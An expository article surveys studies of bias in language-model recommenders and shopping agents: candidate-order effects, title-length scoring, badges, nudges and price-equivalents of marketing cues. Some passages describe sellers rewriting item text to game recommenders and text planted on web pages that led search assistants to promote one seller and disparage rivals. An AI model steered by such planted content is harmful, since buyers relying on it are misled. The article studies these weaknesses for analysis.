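Bito, Ren and He (2025), in *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations*, measured how much the order of the candidates in a list affects the way Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, ranks them. They used two public collections of ratings, MovieLens for films and Amazon Books. The model ranked each list twice, the second time with the list reversed. The researchers compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of item pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other.

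Tau averaged 0.67 for lists of ten films and 0.47 for lists of 30. At 0.47, the rankings disagreed on about 27% of pairs, or about 115 of the 435 pairs in a list of 30. The corresponding results for books were 0.55 and 0.47. Results were similar for popular and obscure films, which suggests that this effect has little to do with how familiar the titles are.

Some of that disagreement was random, because the model sampled its answers and could have ranked the same list differently each time. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, removed this randomness by deriving each ranking from the model's probabilities, so the same prompt always gave the same result. They gave three smaller models, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, each list of 25 films or books in 20 different orders. Tau averaged between 0.58 and 0.70, so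 changing the order alone reversed 15% to 21% of pairs. All the models in these two studies are open-weight and fairly small by current standards, so the figures may not hold for the leading commercial models.

The direction of position bias also varies. The survey by Wang and colleagues cites evidence that models favour items at the start of the list, but when ranking films, Llama 3.2 3B put later items in its top five more often than earlier ones. A shop therefore can't correct for position bias by assuming the first item always benefits.

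This effect comes only from the order of the items, since the text about each item stays the same. It is also a systematic error if the search engine always lists candidates in the same way, such as best match first, because the same products then gain or lose with every customer. Shuffling the list for each request would make the error random, but it wouldn't make any single ranking more accurate. Order can matter for shopping agents too, though a shop has more control over a reranker because the shop writes the reranker's prompt.

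### Why an accuracy score can miss this

Suppose a customer is about to buy jacket B, and the model simply returns three jackets in the order it received them.

| Order in the prompt | Model's ranking | A or B | B or C | A or C | Place of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A, B, C | A | B | A | 2nd |
| C, B, A | C, B, A | B | C | C | 2nd |

The two rankings order every pair of items oppositely, so tau is −1. But B, the item the customer bought, is second in both, so an accuracy score based only on that item's position is the same for both. With one relevant item in second place, nDCG is $1/\log_2 3$, or 0.63. A stable ranker that always put B second would also score 0.63.

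Averaging over customers can hide even more. If a model ranks the right jacket first for 500 of 1,000 customers when the items are listed in one order, and for the other 500 when they are listed in another, accuracy is 50% both times, even though changing the order reversed the result for every customer.

To detect such contradictions, Bito and colleagues recorded $q(i,j)$, the share of the 20 orders in which item $i$ ranked above item $j$. They then looked for the single ranking that best fitted these shares and measured how much still contradicted it. For $K$ items, this inconsistency is

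$$\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{i \text{ above } j} \bigl(1 - q(i,j)\bigr),$$

where the sum runs over all pairs in the best-fitting ranking. It is 0 if the order of the list never matters and 0.5 at worst. In the jacket example, every $q(i,j)$ is 0.5, so the inconsistency is 0.5. For Llama 3.2 3B with films, it was 0.11.

The same study measured how much a model's preference between two items depended on whether each appeared near the start, middle or end of the list. For an average pair of films, Llama's preference varied by 48 percentage points between the most and least favourable placements. That probably overstates the effect of position, because with only 20 orders, each of the nine combinations of placements came up about twice.

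In *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between accuracy and consistency in document search. They compared five trained models whose nDCG scores differed by no more than 0.010, and kept every document that scored above a threshold. When they reordered the candidates, the sets of documents each model kept overlapped by 0.66 for the least stable model and 0.84 for the most stable. A shop that shows only products above a certain score could have the same problem, though they did not test product recommendation.

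### Reducing the effect of order

The simplest remedy is to shuffle the candidates several times, rank them each time and combine the results. Another is iterative selection, in which the model picks the best item, the software removes it, and the model picks again from the rest. The table shows how these methods compared in the 2026 study by Bito and colleagues, for Llama 3.2 3B and lists of 25 films. The hit rate is the share of lists in which a relevant film reached the top five.

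| Method | Model calls per list | Hit rate | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ranking | 1 | 55.6% | 0.64 |
| Three shuffled rankings, combined | 3 | 54.8% | 0.75 |
| Iterative selection with reshuffling | 25 | 56.3% | 0.83 |
| Calibration (STELLA) | up to 10, after a one-off calibration | 59.2% | 0.12 |

Iterative selection gave the most consistent rankings for all three models on both datasets, but it needed 25 calls that must run one after another. A slow search page could do a shop more harm than an unstable ranking.

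Iterative selection can also make the ranking less accurate. Bito and colleagues (2025) measured the share of a user's three favourite candidates that reached the top five. Iterative selection raised that share from 43% to 50% for lists of 30 films, but lowered it from 53% to 44% for lists of 30 books. Consistency improved in both cases. Picking several items at a time requires fewer calls but loses some of the benefit. With 20 films, tau was 0.72 when the model picked one film at a time, 0.61 when it picked five at a time, and 0.55 for a single ranking.

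STELLA, the calibration method, had the highest hit rate in every comparison and by far the lowest consistency. It first measures how the model's choices depend on an item's position, then uses those measurements to correct later choices. This evened out how often each position reached the top five, but the rankings it produced from different input orders were almost unrelated. A developer who looked only at hit rates, or only at how evenly positions were represented in the top five, would have chosen the least consistent method. However, STELLA's designers aimed for accuracy rather than consistency, and the researchers had to adapt it to produce full rankings.

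Changes to training add computation mostly before the system goes live. Frohmann and colleagues showed a model the same candidates in two orders during training and penalized it for scoring them differently. This roughly doubled the computation per training step, but the trained model needed only one call per list. It selected documents more consistently than ten averaged calls to a model without this training did. When another model answered questions from the top-ranked documents, reordering the candidates still changed its answer 12.5% of the time, compared with 14.9% to 16.4% for three other training methods designed to deal with order.

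A more radical option is to change how the model processes the prompt. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *One Pass, Any Order*, kept each candidate's text from affecting how the model processed the others, and numbered each candidate's words as if that candidate came first. For Llama 3.2 3B with films, tau was 0.99, compared with 0.89 for ordinary fine-tuning, but nDCG fell from 0.85 to 0.82. For Mistral 7B with books, nDCG fell by more, from 0.46 to 0.42, or about a tenth.

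The model in this design can no longer compare candidates with one another, which may explain the lost accuracy. QuintoAndar's model has a similar limitation because it scores each home separately. The company partly makes up for this by giving the model information on how the home's price and features compare with those of the others, which raised nDCG by about 0.8%.

### Title length and predictable words

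A recommender that writes out titles has no candidate list, so it can't be sensitive to candidate order. Its choice depends on the probability it gives to each title as a sequence of tokens, the words and pieces of words that models process. At each step, the software allows only tokens that continue some title in the shop's catalogue. After "Summit Pro", for example, "Shell" might be the only continuation allowed.

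A title's score is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Since no probability exceeds 1, adding tokens can't raise the product and usually lowers it. Suppose a short title has two tokens with a probability of 0.2 each, and a long title has two equally difficult tokens followed by two easy ones with a probability of 0.9 each:

$$0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04, \qquad 0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \approx 0.032.$$

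The short title ranks higher because it has fewer tokens. The usual correction is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities. This gives the short title 0.20 and the long one 0.42, so the long title now ranks well ahead, but only because its last two words were easy to predict.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LBR*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on Amazon purchases and found that the model recommended items with short titles too often without the correction for length, and items with long titles too often with it. The survey by Wang and colleagues credits Bao and colleagues with identifying the underlying problem, which is that averaging over length favours titles full of high-probability words.

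Li and colleagues instead weighted each token by $\log_2 n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens the catalogue allowed at that step, so a choice among 256 tokens counts eight times as much as a choice between two. If the difficult tokens in the example had 256 alternatives and the easy ones had two, the short title would score 0.20 and the long one 0.24.

Title length also affects how much each past purchase influences the recommendation, because a longer title gives the model more tokens. A tent with a twelve-word title can count for more than boots with a two-word title. Li and colleagues corrected for this as well, but nearly all of the improvement came from the new way of scoring titles. With both corrections, the customer's next toy purchase appeared in the top ten 4.6% of the time, up from 3.1%, and the method required almost no extra computation. Such low figures are normal for this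 task, since the model was choosing from nearly 12,000 toys.

A seller can lengthen a title without changing the product, but a long title may also contain useful information. When Li and colleagues cut or summarized the items' text to equalize its length, accuracy did not consistently improve and sometimes fell.

### When the instruction outweighs the history

Fine-tuning greatly improves accuracy and reduces the effect of candidate order. In *One Pass, Any Order*, ordinary fine-tuning raised Llama 3.2 3B's nDCG with films from 0.24 to 0.85 and its tau from 0.54 to 0.89. But fine-tuning can also make the model rely less on information about the user.

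In *Does LLM Focus on the Right Words?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same Llama model on Amazon purchases. They then masked different parts of the prompt to measure how much each affected the prediction. Before fine-tuning, the task description and the user's history had about equal influence. Afterwards, the task description had 4.7 times as much influence as the history for toys and 6.6 times as much for clothing.

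The task description is the same for every user, so it can't help the model tell one user's taste from another's. The researchers trace the problem to the training data, where the description appears in every example but any particular past purchase appears in only a few. The model therefore easily learns which titles tend to follow the description.

To see which items benefited, they replaced the user's history with "N/A" and calculated how probable each title was from the remaining text. They divided the items into five equal groups by this probability. Nearly 80% of the model's top recommendations came from the group with the most probable titles, although that group made up only about 20% of users' later purchases.

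This effect comes from the wording, because a different title for the same toy would have a different probability. Similarly, when Qwen3 relied on the label "Highest Reward", an expectation based on words displaced evidence about the case at hand. But Qwen3 had mostly failed to collect that evidence, whereas this model had the user's history in its prompt. Telling the model to use the history may not be enough. LinkedIn's sample prompt specifies a 70% weight for the member's past activity, but only a test can show whether a model follows such an instruction.

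To correct this, the researchers gave more weight during training to words the model predicts poorly, which tend to be those it can't guess from the task description. The next purchase then appeared in the top ten recommendations 4.1% of the time for toys, up from 3.3%, and 2.5% of the time for clothing, up from 1.6%. Training took about as long as ordinary fine-tuning. Recommendations also spread more evenly across the five groups, which matters to sellers whose products have unusual names.

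### Machine-written and rewritten text

An item's rank may also depend on whether a person or a machine wrote its description. The survey by Wang and colleagues reports Zhou and colleagues' finding that recommenders based on language models favour machine-written content, and that a feedback loop strengthens this preference. *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems* (2026) notes that this could narrow the range of sources a recommender draws on.

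*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) recounts earlier experiments in document search, where models also favoured machine-written passages over human-written ones with the same meaning. One hypothesis is that these models treat predictable text as more relevant, which would mean the effect comes from style rather than from meaning or layout. How much this matters in a shop is less certain, because two descriptions rarely say exactly the same thing and the machine-written one may simply be more complete.

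Sellers can also exploit a recommender's sensitivity to wording. *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation* (2024) describes how rewriting only an item's title can raise its exposure. *Adversarial Text Rewriting for Text-aware Recommender Systems* (2024) reports the same effect from rewriting whole descriptions of Amazon books. Replacing individual words had little or no effect, and GPT-4's rewrites were less effective than those of a model trained specifically to raise an item's rank.

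These rewrites would be hard to detect from overall accuracy, because they changed only the target items' descriptions, not the recommender. One recommender's average error in predicted ratings was 0.76816 with the rewritten descriptions and 0.76821 without them.

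## Product wording, badges and price in shopping agents

Unlike a shop's own reranker, a shopping agent works for the buyer and cannot control the page it is given. The shop decides which product appears first and which one gets a badge, and each seller writes its own description to win sales.

Visa counted agents' failures but did not separate them by cause. Three research groups have tried to isolate the page's influence by building shops, or parts of shops, whose contents they controlled.

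### A mock shop with shuffled products

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues describe ACES, a simulated online shop. Its page shows eight products in two rows of four, each with a title, price, star rating and number of reviews. The products are real Amazon products from eight categories, including toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. The agent looks at a screenshot of the page and names the product it chooses. It doesn't scroll, open product pages or read reviews.

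Before each run, software shuffled the products' positions, altered their prices, ratings and review counts, and added badges at random. "Sponsored" marks an advertisement, "Overall Pick" is the shop's endorsement, and a scarcity tag means a product may run out. Because the badges were assigned at random, badged products were no better on average than the others, so if an agent chose them more often, the badge was the reason.

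The researchers then fitted a choice model, which gives every product a score and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{u_j}}{\sum_k e^{u_k}}, \qquad u_j = \theta_j + \beta_b\, b_j - \beta_p \ln(\text{price}_j) + \dots$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the product's own appeal, $b_j$ is 1 if the product has the badge and 0 if not, and the dots stand for the product's position, rating and number of reviews. $\beta_b$ measures how strongly the badge affects the agent, and $\beta_p$ measures how strongly price does.

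The table gives the results for three models. The first four rows show how often a model would choose a product that it would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "Overall Pick" | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| With "Sponsored" | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| With a rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| With no change | 10% | 10% | 10% |
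| Price multiple that "Overall Pick" offsets | 1.92 | 1.65 | 2.38 |
| Price multiple that twice as many reviews offset | 1.19 | 1.37 | 1.17 |

The price multiples come from asking how much dearer a badged product could be before the badge stopped helping it. If its price rises from $p$ to $p'$, its score falls by $\beta_p \ln(p'/p)$. The badge makes up for this exactly when that loss equals $\beta_b$, so

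$$\frac{p'}{p} = \exp\left(\frac{\beta_b}{\beta_p}\right).$$

For Claude Sonnet 4, the badge coefficient $\beta_b$ was 1.060 for "Overall Pick" and the price coefficient $\beta_p$ was 1.623, which gives a price multiple of $\exp(\beta_b/\beta_p) = \exp(0.653)$, or 1.92. According to the fitted model, Claude Sonnet 4 would find a mouse pad with the badge as attractive at $38 as the same mouse pad without it at $20. This extrapolates along the fitted curve, so it holds only if price affects the agent in the same way across a near-doubling as across smaller changes. The ranking of the three models is probably more reliable than the multiples.

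The "Sponsored" label slightly reduced a product's chance of being chosen. For Claude Sonnet 4, the same formula implies that a product would need to be about 8% cheaper to offset the label. Advertising can still be worthwhile because it also buys a better place on the page. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the second row to the first helped it about as much as halving its price. The scarcity tag had no clear effect on those two models and made Gemini somewhat less likely to choose the product.

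Some of these weights are odd even where the attribute is real evidence of quality. A higher rating is a good reason to prefer a product, but in GPT-4.1's choices an extra tenth of a star offset a 67% price increase. Few shoppers would pay $50 rather than $30 for a lamp because its rating was 4.6 stars instead of 4.5.

### Where a product stands on the page

Shopping agents are sensitive to layout, much as rerankers are sensitive to the order of their candidates. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when the product was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was second or third in the top row. In the top left corner, the gain was only half as large.

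The researchers also gave the agents the same information as a plain text list, to check whether the effect of position came from how models process images. Position still mattered, but the best place depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first product in the list, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. A shop therefore could not find one order that would be fair to its sellers with every agent. Columbia Business School concludes that sellers have to consider which agent they want to appeal to as well as where their product appears.

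Favouring the top of the page makes some sense in a real shop, since shops tend to put their best matches there. ACES placed products at random, but the agents could not know that, so the researchers told them to ignore position. This barely reduced the effect of position, in either the screenshot or the list. A second version told the agents to ignore position and put price first. They became much more sensitive to price and gave less weight to "Overall Pick", but products near the top kept some of their advantage.

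A model can follow "prioritize price" by comparing numbers on the page. To follow "ignore position", it would have to notice how position was affecting it and correct for that, which may be much harder. Similarly, in the bandit experiments, warning the two open models that names might mislead helped little, but directly telling them to explore helped a lot.

### Concentrated demand and model updates

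When the ACES researchers ran each category 1,000 times with the positions shuffled, the agents often concentrated their purchases on a few products and never chose some of the others. This can be reasonable for one customer with no stated preferences: if one stapler is the best of the eight, the agent should buy it every time. But an agent that knows nothing about its users would buy the same stapler for a million customers, whereas human shoppers spread their purchases over many sellers because they have different tastes, budgets and habits.

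Model updates provide better evidence that something is wrong. A new version's favourites could differ sharply from its predecessor's even though the products and pages had not changed. If there were good reasons to favour one stapler, both versions should usually have favoured it. Either one version misjudged the products, or the products differed so little that almost anything could change the choice. In both cases, the stapler's seller could lose most of its agent-made sales overnight.

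Newer model versions improved on tests with a clear right answer. In one test, eight products were identical except that one cost 1% less. An agent choosing at random would miss the cheaper one 87.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed it in 64% of runs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 21% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 0.5%. GPT-4o missed it in 26% and GPT-4.1 in 9%.

Newer models didn't always do better, though. When one product had a rating 0.1 stars higher than the rest, Claude Sonnet 3.7 failed to choose it in 7% of runs and its successor failed in 29%. In their explanations, the agents sometimes treated all eight products as the same, sometimes identified the better one but bought another without giving a reason, and sometimes deliberately rejected it, for example because they preferred the "standard" price that the other seven shared.

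### What a rewritten description can gain

Sellers can use language models too. In another ACES experiment, the researchers gave a model acting as the seller's assistant the page, one product's features and every product's current sales. They asked it to rewrite that product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features or adding irrelevant keywords. They then repeated the same 200 shopping runs with the new description.

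After the rewrite, the product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points when Claude Sonnet 4 was the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. But the rewrite made no statistically significant difference in 18 of the 24 combinations of category and buyer. In the other six, it raised the share by between 9 and 24 points. GPT-4.1, for example, bought one mouse pad 21.8 points more often, and Gemini bought one phone cover 23.6 points more often. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone should produce about one significant result in 24 comparisons, so it probably doesn't explain all six.

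Some of these gains may have been good for the buyer. An accurate description can make clear a feature that the old one obscured, as when QuintoAndar's model detected from a flat's description that the building had a laundry. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from making useful facts easier to find and how much from phrasing that suited the model.

### Nudges added to a working shop

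In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) let agents browse, whereas ACES showed its agents a single page. Their tool, ABxLab, sits between an agent and a website and edits each page before the agent sees it. The MIT Media Lab notes that this can turn any existing website into a test.

The researchers used a replica shop that other groups had built for testing agents. Each trial opened two product pages in separate tabs, and the agent had to decide which product was better and put it in the basket. The two products were in the same category, and they differed by at most 10 points in rating on a 100-point scale and at most 50% in price. ABxLab added a sentence under the title of the first product, the second or neither.

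The study used ten such sentences, which the researchers call nudges. Some appealed to authority ("Wirecutter's top pick") or popularity ("purchased by 50,000+ customers"), and others to scarcity ("available only for the next hour"). Two gave reasons not to buy, either that a newer version existed or that the buyer couldn't return the product. Of the last two, one offered free shipping and the other a free second item. Combining the ten nudges with 50 pairs of products and three conditions gave 1,500 different trials. The study tested 17 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, in more than 80,000 trials overall.

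Thirty people together made the same 1,500 choices in a simpler, two-option interface. A nudge changed their probability of choosing a product by 9.9 percentage points, a lower price by 9.4, a higher rating by 5 and the order of the products by 4. The effects on agents were often three to ten times as large, and the largest exceeded 90 points. Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are "strongly biased choosers" and more susceptible than people.

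Large effects of price and rating in an agent could partly mean that it reads the page carefully every time, which tired participants in an online study might not. Suppose two shoppers are choosing between two products and care only about price, but the second checks the prices half the time and otherwise picks at random. The first always buys the cheaper product, while the second buys it 75% of the time. Being cheaper therefore raises a product's chance of being bought by 100 percentage points with the first shopper and 50 with the second, although the first is only more consistent, not more biased.

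The nudges also differ in how much useful information they give the buyer. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" halves the price of each item, free shipping saves money, and a no-returns policy is a real drawback, so an agent should consider all three to serve its user well. The fact that an offer ends in an hour gives an agent little reason to buy. On average, the ten sentences have a considerable effect on agents' choices, but the average doesn't show how much of that effect is systematic error. The effect of order is the clearest error, since the order of two browser tabs carries no information about the products in them.

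The effect of a nudge depends on how close the choice was to begin with, which varies with the differences in rating and price between the two products. Cherep and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with pairs that had equal ratings, and then with pairs that also had equal prices.

### Raising the price until the sentence stops working

Closely matched products make it hard to measure how strongly wording affects an agent's choice. If two pairs of headphones are otherwise equal, almost any sentence added to one description could decide the choice, so a strong sentence and a weak one may look equally effective.

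Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, get around this by measuring cues in money. A cue here is a sentence, badge or framing added to an option that may move the choice. They present two products with the same price, rating, number of ratings and specifications, and add a cue to one. Then they raise the price of that product in steps until the model chooses it only half the time. The premium at that point is the cue's price-equivalent. If $S(g)$ is the share of trials in which the model chooses the product with the cue when it costs a fraction $g$ more than the other, then

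$$PE = \inf\{\,g : S(g) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\},$$

which is the smallest premium at which that share has fallen to one half.

When both products had the same price, GPT-4o, the main model tested, chose the one described as "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" in all 144 trials. When that product cost 12.9% more, GPT-4o chose it half the time, so the description offset a price difference of about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones.

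A model may prefer one of the two products or tend to pick whichever comes first. To separate the cue's effect from these influences, the researchers put the cue on each product equally often and showed the cued product first in exactly half of the trials. They ran each of the four resulting arrangements six times, giving 24 trials for every pair at every price. With six pairs of headphone products and eight premiums from 0 to 26%, each cue took 1,152 trials. They estimated the price-equivalent, the premium at which the model chooses the cued product half the time, by drawing a straight line between the results at the two nearest premiums. For example, if the model chose the cued product in 58% of trials at a 12% premium and in 42% at 18%, the price-equivalent would be 15%.

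The table shows the results for GPT-4o, including a repeat of the test with six pairs of coffee machines.

| Sentence added to the product | Headphones | Coffee machines |
|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9% | 15.0% |
| "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." | 21.4% | 21.4% |
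| A recommendation by experts in the product | 19.8% | 21.6% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it.", against "1 out of 10 buyers returns it." | 22.3% | over 26% |
| A neutral factual sentence | 2.0% | 1.5% |

The jump between 1,000 and 10,000 customers is large, but the number may not have caused it, because the second sentence also adds the word "best-selling". Sentence length doesn't explain much of the effect, since the claim about 10,000 customers was still worth 10.6% on headphones when the other product had a neutral sentence of the same length.

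### Why choice rates mislead

At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the headphones with "Only a few left in stock" 95% of the time and those with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" 72% of the time. Judging by these rates alone, the scarcity line appears to have the stronger effect.

Ranking the wordings by the price premium they could overcome reverses that order. The scarcity line lost its majority at a premium of 1.6%, or about $2 on $130 headphones, while the framing of the return rate kept its majority up to 22.3%, or $29. The scarcity line reliably decides GPT-4o's choice when prices are equal, but a small price difference outweighs it. Even the neutral sentence won nearly every trial at equal prices, but it lost its majority at a premium of just 2%.

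The opposite pattern, a modest choice rate with a high price-equivalent, could arise if the framing determines the choice in some trials, whatever the price, and has little influence in the rest. The comparison also isn't perfectly even, because both products in the framing test had a sentence about returns, while only one product in the scarcity test had an added sentence. Buecheler and colleagues note that this difference doesn't change which price-equivalent is larger.

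Choice rates can also hide position bias. When positions are balanced, a model that always picks the first product will choose the one with the cue exactly half the time, which looks like indifference. Llama 3.1 8B chose the first product in about 97% of trials, and the researchers left it out of their comparison of models. GPT-4o chose the first product in 56% of trials overall and about 65% when the cue was weak. Its price-equivalents also depended on position. The expert recommendation was worth 25.7% when the recommended product came first and 13.1% when it came second.

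Reporting the price-equivalents with decimals greatly overstates their precision. The 113,472 trials tested each cue in each category on only six pairs of products. More trials with the same pairs make the estimates for those pairs more precise but provide no information about other pairs. For the claim about 10,000 customers, the six individual estimates ranged from 10% to more than 26%. Rewording the shopping request in four equivalent ways changed the figures for strong cues by up to about 8 percentage points, and in one wording the best-seller claim had a larger effect than the framing of returns. Cues at about 2% are still clearly weaker than those at about 20%, but the order of the strongest cues is uncertain. Headphones and coffee machines are both durable electrical goods, and cues may work differently for hotel rooms or soap.

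### The same sentence in different models

The other models behaved differently. The first column of figures in this table gives the share of trials in which each model chose the more expensive of two identical products when their prices differed by 10% and no cue was present. The other columns give price-equivalents for headphones.

| Model | Chose the dearer product | 10,000 customers | Experts | Scarcity | Return framing |
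|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 12.9% | 19.8% | 1.6% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35% | 10.4% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet | 1% | 1.8% | 1.6% | 0 or less | 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku | 18% | 9.8% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| Nova Micro | 44% | over 110% | 1.9% | 1.2% | over 110% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 13.4% | 14.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Jev | 0% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Amazon's Nova Micro is at the top because it barely responds to price, not necessarily because it is more gullible than the other models. It buys the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time, so it will keep buying a product described with a mildly attractive sentence at almost any price.

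A price-equivalent is in effect the size of a cue's effect divided by the model's sensitivity to price. The price multiple in ACES is likewise $\beta_b$ divided by $\beta_p$. If a cue has the same effect on two agents but one is a quarter as sensitive to price, the cue's price-equivalent will be four times as high for that agent. Claude Sonnet, by contrast, usually chose the product that experts recommended when prices were equal, but it was so sensitive to price that a 1.6% premium cancelled the effect of the recommendation.

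The ratio is still what matters to a buyer, because it shows how much extra money the agent might spend. A developer fixing the problem needs both parts of the ratio, because an agent that ignores price needs a different fix from one that is easily swayed by wording or badges.

Scarcity wording did little to help a product with any of these models. Claude Sonnet chose the product with the scarcity line in only 19% of trials at equal prices. ACES had also found no benefit from scarcity tags with its three models. The results are fairly consistent, but Buecheler and colleagues tested only one scarcity sentence, and a different one could do better.

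Unlike the others, Jev, from TypeSafe AI, outputs a probability for each option instead of writing text. Most cues did not affect its choices, but the claim about 100,000 customers was worth 15.4%. When the researchers gave it the same product details as structured data instead of ordinary text, the value of the claim about 10,000 customers rose from 2.0% to 10.8%. At least one of these figures is therefore a poor guide to what the claim is worth.

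### Whether believing "best-selling" is an error

An agent that prefers the best-selling headphones is doing what many careful people do. If 10,000 customers bought a product and the shop still sells it, it probably isn't terrible. When two products are otherwise identical and cost the same, using this information can't hurt the buyer, even if it turns out to be worthless.

The agents also responded to what the claims meant. Buecheler and colleagues labelled some coffee machines "Recommended by audio experts". GPT-4o valued this line at only 1.9%, compared with 21.6% for a recommendation from suitable experts, and Jev never chose the machine with the irrelevant line in 144 trials at equal prices. A model that reacted only to the word "recommended" would have treated the two lines alike. Similarly, in the bandit experiments, Gemini ignored words like "fabulous" and relied on garment names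 that gave information about the weather.

But there are reasons to think that GPT-4o overvalues these claims. The product cards already showed the same star rating and number of ratings for both products, which gave much of the information that a claim of popularity provides. Sellers also write these claims themselves and could make them about any product, so the claims should count for less than ratings from many customers. The researchers stipulated that every claim was true, but the agent could not check. "Overall Pick" is harder to fake because the shop awards it, although a shop may have its own reasons for promoting a product.

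None of this proves an error, because nobody knows how much better the best-selling headphones are. If popular products last 20% longer on average, a 12.9% premium is reasonable. Buecheler and colleagues acknowledge that for cues like these, the price-equivalent combines the value of the information with the effect of its presentation.

The return-rate test avoids this difficulty because "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" describe the same return rate, so no fact about product quality can justify paying more for one than for the other. GPT-4o would still choose the first product more often than not at a premium of 20%, or $26 on a $130 pair of headphones.

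Wording seems a thin basis for paying a fifth more when the actual rates appear side by side and match, though the choice of words may carry some information. In a conversation between people, it can be sensible to infer that a seller who draws attention to returns is less proud of the product than one who mentions satisfied customers. But neither Llama 3.3 70B nor Jev showed any preference between the two sentences. GPT-4o itself put no value on a change from a percentage to a fraction, so it does not respond to every change in how a number is written.

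A similar test with longer descriptions used twelve truthful rewrites for one product, all containing the same facts and cues. The premium that GPT-4o would accept ranged from 2.3% to 8.0% across these rewrites. The test involved only one pair of products, but it suggests that wording has an effect even when a seller adds no new claim. This may partly explain why the gains from rewriting were uneven in ACES.

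### What sellers stand to gain

If a sentence in a product listing is worth 13% of the price to an agent, the seller can keep the old price and win more sales, or raise it by 13% and still win about half the sales against an identical rival. Finding such a sentence takes little effort. Buecheler and colleagues tested nine cues on five pairs of headphones and picked the one with the highest price-equivalent. In new trials, its price-equivalent was 13.3 percentage points higher than the average of the nine.

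The advantage may not last, because competitors can copy the sentence. If both pairs of headphones carry the same claim, it favors neither, and any seller who leaves it out falls behind. Buecheler and colleagues cite earlier research in which text planted on web pages led commercial search assistants to promote one seller's product and disparage its competitors. As more sellers adopted the tactic, the assistants recommended all the products less often. The researchers compared this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by doing something that leaves everyone worse off when all of them do it.

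We can only speculate about how common this will become in ordinary shops. None of these experiments let sellers respond to one another. In the ACES rewriting test, one seller changed its description while the other seven left theirs alone. Real competitors would react, and shops might change their rules or remove unsupported claims.

### How well the results apply to newer models

Most of the detailed figures come from models that are now old. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all have successors, as do GPT-5 and the other leading models in ABxLab. Buecheler and colleagues published their audit in 2026, but its reference model, GPT-4o, dates from 2024. The ACES researchers also left out models that reason at length before answering, because they expected shoppers to want quick replies.

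Besbes and colleagues later extended ACES to Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview and found the same general pattern. These models were more likely to choose products that were cheaper, had better ratings and more reviews, or were endorsed by the shop, and less likely to choose sponsored ones. The effect of a product's position still varied between models. Newer models have since replaced these three as well.

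*The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025), a separate benchmark with a similar name, tested how well models complete consumer tasks when they can search the web. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 28.1% on the shopping tasks, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash at 18.5% and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at 15.7%. The benchmark measures competence, not susceptibility to cues, so an agent could score much better and still choose a more expensive product because of how its description is worded. Sun and colleagues also found that GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were sensitive to framing, which is another reason not to assume that newer agents are immune.

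## Familiar names against the supplied data

A familiar name can influence a decision through information that appears nowhere in the prompt, unlike a claim such as "best-selling," which a reader can see and discount.

In *Epistemic Blinding*, Cuccarese (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude a table of measurements for 100 genes and asked it to rank the 20 best drug targets for a type of colorectal cancer, using only the table. Claude ranked the gene KRAS first and cited its "proven therapeutic tractability via covalent RAS inhibitors", meaning that drugs against it already exist. The table contained nothing about drugs. When Cuccarese replaced the gene names with codes, Claude ranked the same gene fifth.

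A model's training text mentions the gene KRAS many times, often alongside cancer and drugs. When the name appears in a prompt, both those associations and the figures in the table influence the ranking, which doesn't show how much each contributed. Codes like "Gene_088" have no such associations, much like the random labels in the bandit experiments. Replacing recognizable names with neutral codes is called blinding, after the clinical-trial practice of hiding which patients received the drug.

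### One company under three names

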